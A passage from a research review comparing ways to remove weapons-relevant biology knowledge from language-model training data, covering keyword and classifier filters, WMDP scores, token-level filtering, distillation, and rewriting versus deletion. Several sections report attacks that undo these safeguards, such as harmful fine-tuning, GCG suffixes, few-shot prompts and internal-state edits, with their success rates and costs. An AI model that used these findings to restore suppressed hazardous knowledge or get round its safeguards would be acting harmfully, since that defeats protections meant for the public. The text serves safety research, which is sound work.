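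A dozen documents are too few to establish an error rate, and O'Brien and colleagues did not measure one on the corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They tested the keyword screen on a labelled set in which about a third of the documents were dual-use. It caught 98% of those, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dual-use. The 98% probably overstates how much the screen catches in the corpus, because most of the dual-use examples were papers from the collection that had supplied the keywords, or rewritten versions of them, and the ones from the web were all pages that the screen had already flagged. Nobody knows how much dangerous material the screen missed in forum posts or in other languages.

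### Why vaccine research looks suspicious

Some of these mistakes are easy to fix, and a better classifier would surely have kept the basketball tournament. Medical research is harder to classify. People who develop a vaccine must grow the microbe, measure how well it infects cells, learn which parts of it the immune system recognises and track how it changes to escape recognition. Someone who wanted to make a disease worse would study much the same things, use the same equipment and describe the work in the same words.

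O'Brien and colleagues print a random sample of 100 terms from their keyword list, and many are everyday vocabulary in a biomedical laboratory, such as the names of enzymes, growth media, immune cells and treatments. The team kept a term only if dual-use papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled papers, so general biology papers could account for up to 60%.

The classifier's training examples may have made it harder to tell dangerous papers from harmless ones. When the WMDP team assembled its 66,360 general biology papers, it used keywords to exclude papers on the biosecurity topics. This kept dangerous papers out of the harmless set, but it probably also excluded many harmless papers on infectious disease. A classifier trained on these sets would learn more about distinguishing virology from botany than about distinguishing a vaccine trial from dangerous research.

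To separate such papers, a filter must assess what a passage would enable a reader to do. That takes expertise and perhaps knowledge of what else has been published.

### How small the hazardous core is

O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B read about 75,000 web pages that the keyword screen had flagged and judge which of them contained the targeted biology. It picked out 8,538, or 11.4%. If those pages were typical of the flagged ones, the targeted biology appears in

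0.114 × 8.42% ≈ 0.96%

of all the web documents. This is close to the 0.94% that the classifier removed when set at 50%, although the classifier had trained partly on the same judgements, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

That is roughly one web page in a hundred, and the share that is actually hazardous is smaller. Llama was instructed to count a document if it matched any topic on a long list, and those topics were WMDP's proxies for the dangerous knowledge. No one has published an estimate of the hazardous share. Outsiders can't make one from the documents O'Brien and colleagues removed, because the researchers have withheld them as a precaution.

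A small core makes it hard to delete dangerous material without deleting much more that is harmless. For any filter,

hazardous share of what it removes = (share of hazardous documents caught × hazardous share of the corpus) ÷ share of the corpus removed

Suppose, for illustration, that one web document in 10,000 belonged to the core, or about 41,000 documents. If the keyword screen caught 98% of them, the hazardous share of what it removed would be 0.98 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.0842, or about 1 in 860. With the classifier set at 50%, the share would rise to about 1 in 96 if the filter still caught 98%, but it would probably catch fewer.

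O'Brien and colleagues expect better filters to work as well while removing far less. That seems plausible, since many of the errors they found were obvious. But removing less helps only if the filter still catches what matters, and Wei reports that narrow deletion had small effects at Anthropic, which is a reason for caution.

### Computer security

These biology figures don't apply to cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's cybersecurity texts, along with texts on physics and chemistry, as examples of what their classifier should keep. Neither cybersecurity nor chemistry has had a comparable audit.

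The nearest figure comes from *Towards Safer Pretraining*, where hacking made up 33% of the toxic material about illegal activities. That works out to roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of all pages. But the paper labels pages as toxic based on their intent, so it classes tutorials on ethical hacking (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to test it) as topical and recommends keeping them. These tutorials can contain the same steps as tutorials for criminals, so a developer who deleted only the toxic pages could leave the techniques in the corpus.

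The phrase counts by Maini and colleagues have the opposite weakness. One of their categories covers the abuse of tools that run code, and many of its phrases are terms that security engineers use every day, so a high count could come from text written by defenders. Under their scoring prompt, a calm explanation of a software flaw would probably score 0, as would a calm description of an experiment.

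Vocabulary is likely to be an even poorer guide to weapons-relevant knowledge in computer security than in biology. Defenders publish detailed accounts of flaws so that others can repair them, and much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. Maini and colleagues trained their models partly on questions and answers from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, where explaining how to prevent a mistake often requires explaining how someone could exploit it.

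## What happens when hazardous documents are deleted

A filter that removes harmless pages and misses some dangerous ones may still be worth using if models trained on the remaining text know much less about the dangerous subject. To find out, a developer has to train one model on the filtered text and another on the full text, then compare them. This is expensive, so few teams have done it, and mostly with models far smaller than commercial ones.

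### Anthropic's paired models

Before filtering out text about CBRN weapons, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of finding it. The method that needed the least compute measured how densely a document used names from a list of sensitive terms. A simple statistical classifier learned from pairs of adjacent words. Another method used two language models, one specialised in harmful text, and flagged any document that the specialised model predicted much better than the ordinary one did. The team also gave written rules to a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked whether each document broke them. They trained a much smaller language model on labelled examples.

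The team had no labelled documents for testing these methods, so it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmless documents were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and for the harmful ones, a version of Claude that does not refuse answered WMDP questions. The team scored most of the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. Claude with its written rules scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small trained model at 0.94.

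Running Claude over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the small model scanned everything, and one version of the filter added Claude as a second step. This two-step filter failed, since models trained on the text it let through did slightly better on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered text. The small model worked better alone, and adding the list of names did not consistently improve results.

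Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones on which Claude had scored well, and that labelled examples may convey a subtle definition of harm better than written rules. A real paper may mention a useful method in passing, whereas a synthetic document written to answer a question about weapons is about little else. If the team deleted only documents that both classifiers flagged, Claude could only return documents that the other classifier had flagged, and it may have returned the most informative ones. Maini and colleagues also relied on a written scoring prompt, so the same doubt applies to their graders. A classifier's score on a test set is weak evidence that its filtering works until someone trains a model on the filtered text.

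For the main experiment, the team trained its pairs of models from scratch, drawing the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. Accuracy on WMDP was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so only the part above that counts as knowledge:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, a reduction of 33%. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so if the two errors are independent, the reduction is between about 28% and 39%. This estimate also assumes that a model with no relevant knowledge would score 25%. If clues in the answer options would let such a model score 28%, the same results would mean that the filter had removed about half of the knowledge.

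Stricter thresholds mainly reduced the models' knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold the team chose, it found no significant loss in those subjects, nor in general knowledge, prose, code or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy. The filter therefore worked as intended, but a score of 33.7% shows that the model had little knowledge of the subject to begin with. The team did not test whether further training or a helpful prompt would restore the lost knowledge.

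### Strong and weak filters in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues used stricter filters on models with more knowledge. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion from web text and 50 billion from the annealing mix. The pretraining runs took place under a computing contract worth $476,000, which helps explain why such experiments are rare. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation for each model.

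The strong filter deleted every document that the keyword screen flagged, in both stages of training. The weak filter did the same to the web text, but in the annealing mix it deleted a flagged document only if the classifier also flagged it. The team then filled the gaps in that mix with documents that only the keyword screen had flagged, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same.

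| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| WMDP biology, without the shortcut questions | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| WMDP biology, cloze version | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

By Chen and colleagues' measure, the strong filter removed 46% of the model's advantage over guessing on the full benchmark, 47% on the version without shortcut questions, and all of it on the cloze version. The common summary that these models score near chance is therefore true only of the cloze version.

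Each format has a weakness that could explain the difference. A model that sees the options can rule some out using ordinary biology, which would make a filtered model look more knowledgeable than it is. The cloze version is so hard that even the unfiltered model scored only 36.3%, so any knowledge that survived filtering would be hard to detect. Interpreted cautiously, the results suggest that deletion removed about half of the measured knowledge, and possibly much more.

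The filtered models might also have scored badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions about biology. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice items, which they had screened for the target subject. Both models gained about two points on the version without shortcut questions, so the gap between them barely changed.

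Filtering did little visible harm to general ability. The weakly filtered model had a higher average score than the unfiltered one, but most of the difference came from a single test, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. This is weak evidence that deleting biology documents improves a model. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

For another of the team's models, the classifier reviewed flagged documents in both stages, so fewer web pages were lost. The model scored 35.3% without the shortcut questions and 25.7% on the cloze version, close to the results for the strong filter, and averaged 57.4% on the general tests. Deleting many of the harmless pages that the keyword screen removed had apparently added little protection.

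### Training the knowledge back in

Safeguards added after training can produce equally low scores, so the stronger argument for deletion is that its effects last. O'Brien and colleagues compared deletion with circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activity only when it processes text on a chosen subject. A second version of circuit breaking also trained the model against simulated attacks on its internal state. Before any tampering, deletion and circuit breaking were about equally effective, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and deletion slightly better on the cloze version.

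The team then retrained all the models on two passes through the 24,453 dual-use papers in the WMDP collection, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest comparable test it found in earlier work had lasted 3,000 steps, with far less text per step. The filtered models resisted this retraining better than those with circuit breaking throughout, and the team estimates that filtering improved on earlier safeguards by more than a factor of ten. The only tampering attack that worked better on the filtered models altered a model's internal state directly. It raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze version, so it may have taught the models to exploit the answer options.

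Retraining the models on harmless text is a more informative test of what deletion does. When the team retrained them on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on dual-use biology did not change. General articles can undo the suppression of knowledge a model already has, but they can hardly teach it specialised virology. This result is expected if the knowledge was missing from the filtered models and only suppressed in the others.

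O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that 305 million tokens is a large obstacle, and they point out in the conference version of *Deep Ignorance* that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate the computing cost of one such run at about $50, which assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing, since even the WMDP material, a mild proxy for the dangerous kind, was expensive to assemble. They add that nobody knows how good an attacker's dataset would have to be.

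Estimates of resistance also vary widely with the test. In Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiment, 0.10 million tokens undid the deletion. O'Brien's team used about 3,000 times as many, but they asked questions about specific facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted biomedical prose.

Changing a model's internal coordinates can also affect how well an attack works. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* describes a short attack that trained two of the *Deep Ignorance* models on WMDP questions for 293 steps. The unfiltered model then answered 60.0% of new questions correctly, and the strongly filtered one answered 45.3%. When the researchers changed the filtered model's coordinates before the same attack, it scored 54.0%. With the same kind of change, the unfiltered model scored only 42.7%.

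Such a change cannot explain the filtered models' lower scores before the attack, because it leaves every answer unchanged. The Wikipedia result is also harder to explain this way. The researchers conclude that deletion may still be useful, but that a developer can't guarantee slow recovery just by showing that information is gone.

### Open-book questions

To test whether filtered models could use information in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,000 abstracts of dual-use biology papers and had it write one multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could already answer and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Models were given only the question in the closed-book version and the abstract as well in the open-book version.

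The filtered models did well when given the abstract, and so did the unfiltered model. The test was deliberately easy, since the answer was in a short passage. It doesn't show that a filtered model could follow a long protocol, notice a missing step or judge which of two conflicting papers to trust.

Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even with the abstract in the prompt, so filtering and circuit breaking covered different weaknesses. But every combination of safeguards failed when the team fine-tuned the models on dual-use papers and then supplied the abstracts.

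A model's ability to read material deleted from its training data could be an advantage for a company that hosts the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a library of dual-use papers only for trusted users. The model could then help a virologist with questions it would answer poorly for other users.

### Deleting words and phrases

Deleting whole documents is crude, because a long and useful paper may contain only a few dangerous sentences. *Bergson* (2026) offers some evidence that knowledge is spread unevenly through text. Its developers retrained the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on a mixture of mostly dual-use papers and estimated how much each token contributed to its score on WMDP biology. They then repeated the training without the most influential 10% of tokens. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10%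 of tokens at random. A developer who could find those tokens could remove much of the knowledge while keeping most of the text.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested filtering the pretraining data. They chose medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the nearby knowledge to keep, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

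They tested two ways of filtering a token. In loss masking, the model still reads the token but gets no reward for predicting it:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ mᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here mᵢ is zero for a flagged token and one for any other. Removal also replaces the flagged token with a blank in the model's input. Suppose "500" is flagged in the sentence "The baker mixes 500 g of strong flour". Under masking, the number stays in the input while the model predicts the rest of the sentence, but the model is never trained to produce it. Under removal, the input shows only that the baker mixes some amount of flour. Masking is the reverse of rewriting, because it keeps the part of the loss that comes from the framing and sets the part that comes from the facts to zero.

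The team labelled individual tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They selected 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that a phrase such as "insert the catheter" would be labelled as a whole. This method was too slow for an entire corpus, so they used the labels to train a classifier with 224 million parameters, which reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text.

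Rathi and Radford first filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens for models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of ability to predict medical text, deleting tokens did less damage to biology than deleting documents. They then expressed the effect on their largest models as a slowdown in computation:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

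Token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document deletion. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. The exact figure is uncertain because the models in the study spanned only about two orders of magnitude in computation, so calculating it appears to require extending the trend below the smallest unfiltered model. The finding that token removal has a large advantage over document deletion is more reliable than the exact ratio.

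The models trained on filtered text also did worse at answering questions, scoring around chance on two sets of medical examination questions. When asked to write answers to common health questions, the model with token filtering was correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. Document deletion had a smaller effect. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Scores on other subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight fall in biology.

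When the team retrained the models on medical papers, document deletion had a smaller advantage over unlearning than in *Deep Ignorance*. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with deleted documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up as a model that had undergone unlearning. Loss masking raised this to 3 times and token removal to 13 times. As in Glarou and Jaggi's work, catching up meant predicting medical prose, which may explain much of the difference from O'Brien's result. Even so, document deletion doesn't always have a tenfold advantage over safeguards added later.

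Maini and colleagues had argued that a model needs exposure to harmful subjects to respond to them properly. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable rise in other refusals. The model trained with document deletion refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal worked better because a model can easily distinguish subjects it was trained on from those it wasn't. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered model at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who deleted several subjects might struggle to set different rules for each.

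This result counts against the objection that a model cannot refuse requests about a subject it was never taught, provided the developer deletes only selected tokens and leaves the surrounding text. The model apparently learns enough from that text to recognise the subject.

Medical text is easier to filter than weapons-relevant text, however. Medicine has a large vocabulary of its own, people write about it constantly, and a general model can learn to identify it. The hazardous core of weapons knowledge is far smaller and shares its vocabulary with vaccine research. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabeled text, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by deleting more text and training larger models, though this somewhat weakened the models' other abilities. The high slowdown for medicine therefore indicates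 roughly what deletion can achieve with good labels, and may not carry over to weapons-relevant text.

### Two models with the same outputs

A developer who discovers dangerous documents after training might prefer to teach the finished model to behave as if it had never seen them. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested the best possible version of this idea in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained one model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs almost matched.

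When the researchers retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual one relearned it much faster. A third model, which started from random parameters and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills. The models gave almost the same outputs before retraining, but some had kept an ability that their outputs did not reveal.

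If a model trained on rewritten documents answered every dangerous question as badly as a model trained without those documents, the warnings might have prevented learning, or the model might have stored the facts and only failed to produce them. To find out, a developer would have to retrain both models and allow for the effects of internal coordinates on recovery.

The experiment also suggests a practical method, which is to suppress the knowledge in a finished model and then train a fresh one to imitate it, a process called distillation. Starting from random parameters is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the finished model and repairing it:

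θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ stands for the parameters after suppression, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the original to erase. A larger α made the suppression harder to undo, but the repair took more computation. At its most robust, this method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires classifying every document.

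The results were weaker on a more realistic task. The team applied the method to Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. The method slowed relearning, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some existing methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects that the repair stage used too little text, equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training corpus. Distillation could help a developer whose filter missed something, but nobody has yet shown in a large model that it works as well as deleting the documents first.

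### Larger models and harder tests

Maiwald and colleagues studied how the effect of deleting training data changes with model size in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from words. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting viral sequences and performed almost the same on others.

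Filtering had a larger effect on larger models because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effects and were scored on how well their rankings correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered version gained 0.196 on viral proteins and a filtered version gained 0.071. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23. Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, had found the same trend in language models.

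However, retraining on the deleted sequences restored nearly all the lost performance within 1.4 billion tokens, compared with about 315 billion in pretraining. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 in computing time. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They did not count the cost of finding the sequences, most of which are public.

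Their results on narrow deletion are more encouraging than Anthropic's experience. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter deleted 42 times as much as the narrowest (4.8% of the training entries, compared with 0.11%) but had only about 1.6 times the effect on predicting viral proteins. The models also did not readily make up for missing groups of viruses by learning from other groups. Language models may fill such gaps more easily, though, because scientific papers often explain the general principle behind a particular result, whereas a protein sequence contains no explanation of how the protein works.

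The trend with size may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few in a prompt. The largest language models in these experiments with a published size had 6.9 billion parameters, and they were weak even for that size. With the shortcut questions removed, the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored 43.2% on WMDP biology, while Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger model from Meta with far more training, scored 64.6%. A weak model has less knowledge to remove, which can make deletion look less effective than it would be in a stronger model. It is also less able to work out what is missing, which can make deletion look more effective. Results from small models therefore don't show whether deletion would work better or worse in a commercial one.

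Multiple-choice questions mainly test recall, but an attacker also needs to combine facts into a working procedure and troubleshoot it. Deletion might reduce those abilities more than it reduces recall, because an error at any step can spoil the whole procedure. It might also reduce them less, if a model can reason from general biology when it has time to think. O'Brien's models had no chat training and answered each question in a single turn, so they had no chance to reason this way. To measure how deletion affects these abilities, a developer would have to train two capable models, one with the dangerous documents and one without, and give both to people working on long troubleshooting tasks.

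## Direct comparisons of deleting and rewriting

Few experiments have directly compared deletion with rewriting, and most of those measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. Two measure the models' knowledge, but one used papers rewritten to be false and the other used invented drugs. Neither tested accurate rewrites of real hazardous documents.

### One ingredient at a time

Maini and colleagues trained a series of models, adding one of their methods at each step. After the usual safety training, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and measured the attack success rate.

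| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only pages graded 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Harmfulness tags added | 8.4% | −11.6 |

Deleting every page graded 1 or higher made the model more compliant than one trained on raw text. Restoring the pages graded 1 to 3 in rewritten form made it less compliant than the raw-text model. This is the best evidence that rewriting shapes behaviour better than deletion does, but rewriting accounts for only 10.2 of the 35.4 points between the deletion model and the finished one.

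The team added its methods in a single order, so the table can't show how well each would work without the ones before it. The most useful addition would be a model trained on pages graded 0, the refusal dialogues and the moral lessons, with no rewritten pages. If the dialogues and lessons lowered compliance just as much without the rewritten pages, a developer could get most of the benefit without keeping the information in the harmful pages.

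The tags brought the largest single improvement. Maini and colleagues tested them at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions in harmful passages, and 5% worked best. But tagged passages keep their original wording, so the least compliant model in the series had also trained on harmful text with any procedures intact.

The graders probably left dry laboratory protocols in every model's training data, so the series says very little about technical knowledge.

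### Starting the rewriting later

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, members of the same group then tested whether a model should train on ordinary safe text before rewritten harmful text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One model trained from the start on a mixture that included rewritten pages and refusals. Two others began with only safe pages and switched to the mixture after 20% or 60% of training. A fourth trained only on safe pages, which makes it a deletion model. The team ran the series with and without harmfulness tags.

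It tested the models right after pretraining, after safety training, and after fine-tuning on school mathematics. It also attacked them with GCG, an automated search for odd strings of text that make a model comply when added to a request. The table gives the starting point that produced the safest model, with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam, the search that steers a model away from the tag.

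| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Deletion alone was never clearly the safest method, and immediately after pretraining it produced the least safe model under ordinary sampling. This agrees with the earlier series, but the two studies share authors, data and model design, so they are not fully independent evidence.

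The team suggests that a model may need a stable grasp of language before it can learn safety lessons well, and that early lessons may teach it shallow rules. SafeBeam may benefit from an early start because it depends on a strong link between the tag and harmful text, which more training would strengthen. These explanations are hypotheses. Models that switched later also saw fewer rewritten pages, so timing and quantity changed together. The team replies that safety did not rise steadily with the number of rewritten pages, which is reasonable but doesn't separate the effects of timing and quantity.

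Introducing the tags earlier also made harmful text easier to tell apart from safe text inside the model. A simple classifier reading the last layer did best when the tags were there from the beginning. This is useful for refusal, but a model that recognises a dangerous subject can still know a great deal about it.

TriviaQA, the study's one test of factual recall, gave mixed results on whether rewriting preserves facts, and its questions are general trivia, so it provides little evidence about technical detail. The model trained with rewritten pages from the start answered 12.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the deletion model. But the model that switched at 60% scored 5.8%, even though its last 240 billion training tokens came from the mixture. In the earlier series, adding rewritten pages had slightly lowered the TriviaQA score.

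The timing that matters may be different for deletion than for rewriting. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that most of the gains from filtering come early in training. A developer could therefore train dual-use material back in later at a reasonable cost, while an attacker would still find it expensive. This does not conflict with the results on rewriting, because the filtering study measured knowledge of a subject and the rewriting study measured compliance.

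### Attacking a model trained without toxic text

O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two of Maini's models, an ordinary one and another trained on data that Maini's team had filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. By that description, neither model had trained on rewritten pages, so the experiment tests deletion but not rewriting.

They fine-tuned both models for about 1,200 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with harmful answers. They also tried GCG, direct changes to the model's internal state, and few-shot prompts, which show the model a series of compliant answers before the real request. GPT-4o graded the responses to 250 new requests. Unlike the judge Maini's team used, it had instructions to consider how correct and specific each answer was.

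The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the ordinary one and was substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompts. Both models resisted the other two attacks fairly well. Circuit breaking protected both models, but training them to respond to requests with confident but useless advice did not.

O'Brien and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that deletion works on precise knowledge but not on propensities. The result fits that hypothesis, since a model can copy a pattern of compliance from its prompt without knowing a rare fact. But the evidence comes from one pair of small models, and the team cautions against extending it to large ones.

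### Biology papers with false content

Teaching a model wrong facts might prevent misuse better than withholding the right ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dual-use biology papers in two ways. In the mild version, Claude replaced numbers, names and technical terms with wrong ones that a layperson wouldn't notice. In the drastic version, it kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the rest with school-level cell biology, until the text was close to nonsense. For a bread recipe, the mild version might list the wrong amount of flour and the wrong kind of yeast, while the drastic version might use muddled facts about magnets to explain why dough rises.

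The team added these false papers to the annealing data of its strongly filtered model. On multiple-choice questions, the models seemed slightly slower to learn dual-use biology when the researchers later trained them on the real papers. On the other tests, the false papers worked no better than deletion and often raised the models' scores.

The team suspects that the questions contained shortcuts, since the model could hardly have learned accurate biology from inaccurate papers. It also suspects that the falsehoods never added up to a coherent belief, because Claude altered each paper separately. If a hundred papers each give a different wrong temperature, for example, the model has no single wrong temperature to learn. This explanation agrees with the work of Slocum and colleagues, who usually needed thousands of documents repeating the same false claim before a model believed it.

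The experiment's mild version kept the framing of a scientific paper and changed the facts. This is nearly the reverse of the safety rewriting that Maini and colleagues propose, which keeps the facts and changes the framing. Anyone measuring knowledge after safety rewriting would need to subtract any part of the score that comes from familiar vocabulary.

### Invented drugs

*Beyond Safe Data* comes closest to testing whether hazardous knowledge remains after rewriting. Li and colleagues built an artificial world with 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 health effects, some of them harmful. The researchers treated a sentence saying that a drug causes a harmful effect as acceptable, since patients need to know about side effects. They treated a sentence as dangerous if it started from the harmful effect and named a drug to produce it, since that tells a reader how to hurt someone.

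The researchers trained small models of 135 million parameters on different versions of this text and taught them all to refuse dangerous questions. They then attacked the models, either by starting the answer for them or by fine-tuning them on harmless data. An attack counted as a success only if the model named a correct drug.

| Treatment of the training text | Success when the attacker starts the answer | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
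|---|---|---|
| Dangerous sentences deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Dangerous sentences rewritten to call the effect dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Every sentence about a harmful effect deleted | near zero | near zero |

Attackers got correct dangerous answers about 1.4 times as often from the model trained on rewritten text as from the one trained with the same sentences deleted. This result fits the argument that facts survive a change of framing, because the rewritten text still linked the drug to the effect. In Maini's series, however, rewriting did better than deletion. The most likely reason for the difference is that Maini's judge counted any substantial compliance, while this test required the right answer.

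The narrow deletion was still far from successful, because the acceptable sentences about side effects continued to link drugs to the harms they cause, and the models could often work back from the harm to the drug. This supports the case against deletion as much as the case for it, because a filter that removes one way of stating a fact leaves all the others.

Deleting every mention of a harmful effect solved the problem but lowered the models' general score from 73.5% to 53.9%. Li and colleagues describe this as severe harm to usefulness, but the general test included questions about harmful side effects, which the models had never seen. If a third of the questions were of this kind and the models got them all wrong, the score would fall to about 49% with no loss on anything else. So the deletion may have done little damage beyond removing the facts it was meant to remove. People may still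 need those facts, and they clearly do for drug side effects.

The experiment has two main weaknesses as a guide to weapons-relevant text. The training data stated each link at least 1,400 times, whereas a rare laboratory detail might appear in only a handful of papers. A correct answer also required a model both to have learned which drug was correct and to answer instead of refusing, so the extra successes after rewriting could reflect more knowledge, fewer refusals or both.

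### Two models and two separate tests

No published study appears to have given WMDP, or a similar test, to a model trained on accurate rewrites of hazardous documents. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a safe model can pass on its safety by supervising another model's answers. They used SafeLM, whose training data included rewritten text, and a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model as teachers, but they tested SafeLM for compliance and the filtered model for knowledge.

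SafeLM, the model trained on rewritten text, and the filtered model each did well on their own test. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, SafeLM's attack success rate rose from 0.16% to 0.80%, while that of an ordinary model with the same safety training rose from 2.58% to 14.16%. The filtered model's score on the cloze version of WMDP biology moved only from 24.6% to 25.2% after the mathematics fine-tuning. SafeLM also withstood some harmful fine-tuning data. On a separate set of unsafe questions, it complied 23.2% of the time when a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, and 40.8% when two-fifths were.

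Swapping the tests would not have settled much, because SafeLM is too weak to show expert knowledge. It scored 26.6% on MMLU, while Shang and colleagues' ordinary model scored 49.6%. This weakness more likely comes from the small scale of training in Maini's project than from rewriting, since Maini's model trained on raw text scored only 27.4%. Shang and colleagues suggest instead that safety pretraining may reduce general ability.

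### The missing experiment

A proper comparison needs models that differ only in how the developer treated the hazardous documents, and that are capable enough to learn from them. Researchers could replace the dangerous subject with an invented craft, as in the proposed test of warning labels. For example, they could write several thousand documents about an imaginary tradition of cheese-making, with its own cultures, temperatures and ageing times. Glarou and Jaggi point out that documents a classifier misses stay in the ordinary training text, so models still learn the subject from them. Researchers could avoid this problem with invented documents because they would know exactly which ones to delete.

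They would train five models:

| Model | What it reads about the cheese |
|---|---|
| Raw | the original documents |
| Deleted | nothing, with general text on dairy science to make up the length |
| Rewritten | the documents with warnings and criticism added and every detail kept |
| Combined | the rewritten documents with quantities and key steps removed |
| Reworded | the documents in new wording, with no warnings |

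The reworded model helps separate two effects of rewriting. If the rewritten model scored lower than the raw one, the warnings might have blocked learning or the new wording might have blurred the details, and comparing it with the reworded model would show which. A sixth model could be trained on documents with the right vocabulary but the wrong facts, to measure how much of any score comes from familiarity with the vocabulary alone.

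This would take less computing than one might expect, because O'Brien and colleagues have released a copy of their strongly filtered model from just before annealing. Their full training run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, and annealing used an eleventh of the tokens, or roughly 1,400 GPU-hours. Five annealing runs would therefore take less than half the computing of one full run. But they would test only text introduced late in training, and timing appears to matter, at least for compliance.

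All five models would then get the same assistant training, including training to refuse questions about the cheese. The researchers would measure knowledge by having each model complete statements about the cheese before it learned to refuse, and willingness by counting attempts to help, right or wrong. They would repeat both measurements after fine-tuning on mathematics and after hostile fine-tuning on questions about half of the recipes. The test after hostile fine-tuning would cover only the other half, because the attack itself would teach the answers to the first.

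The three positions predict different results:

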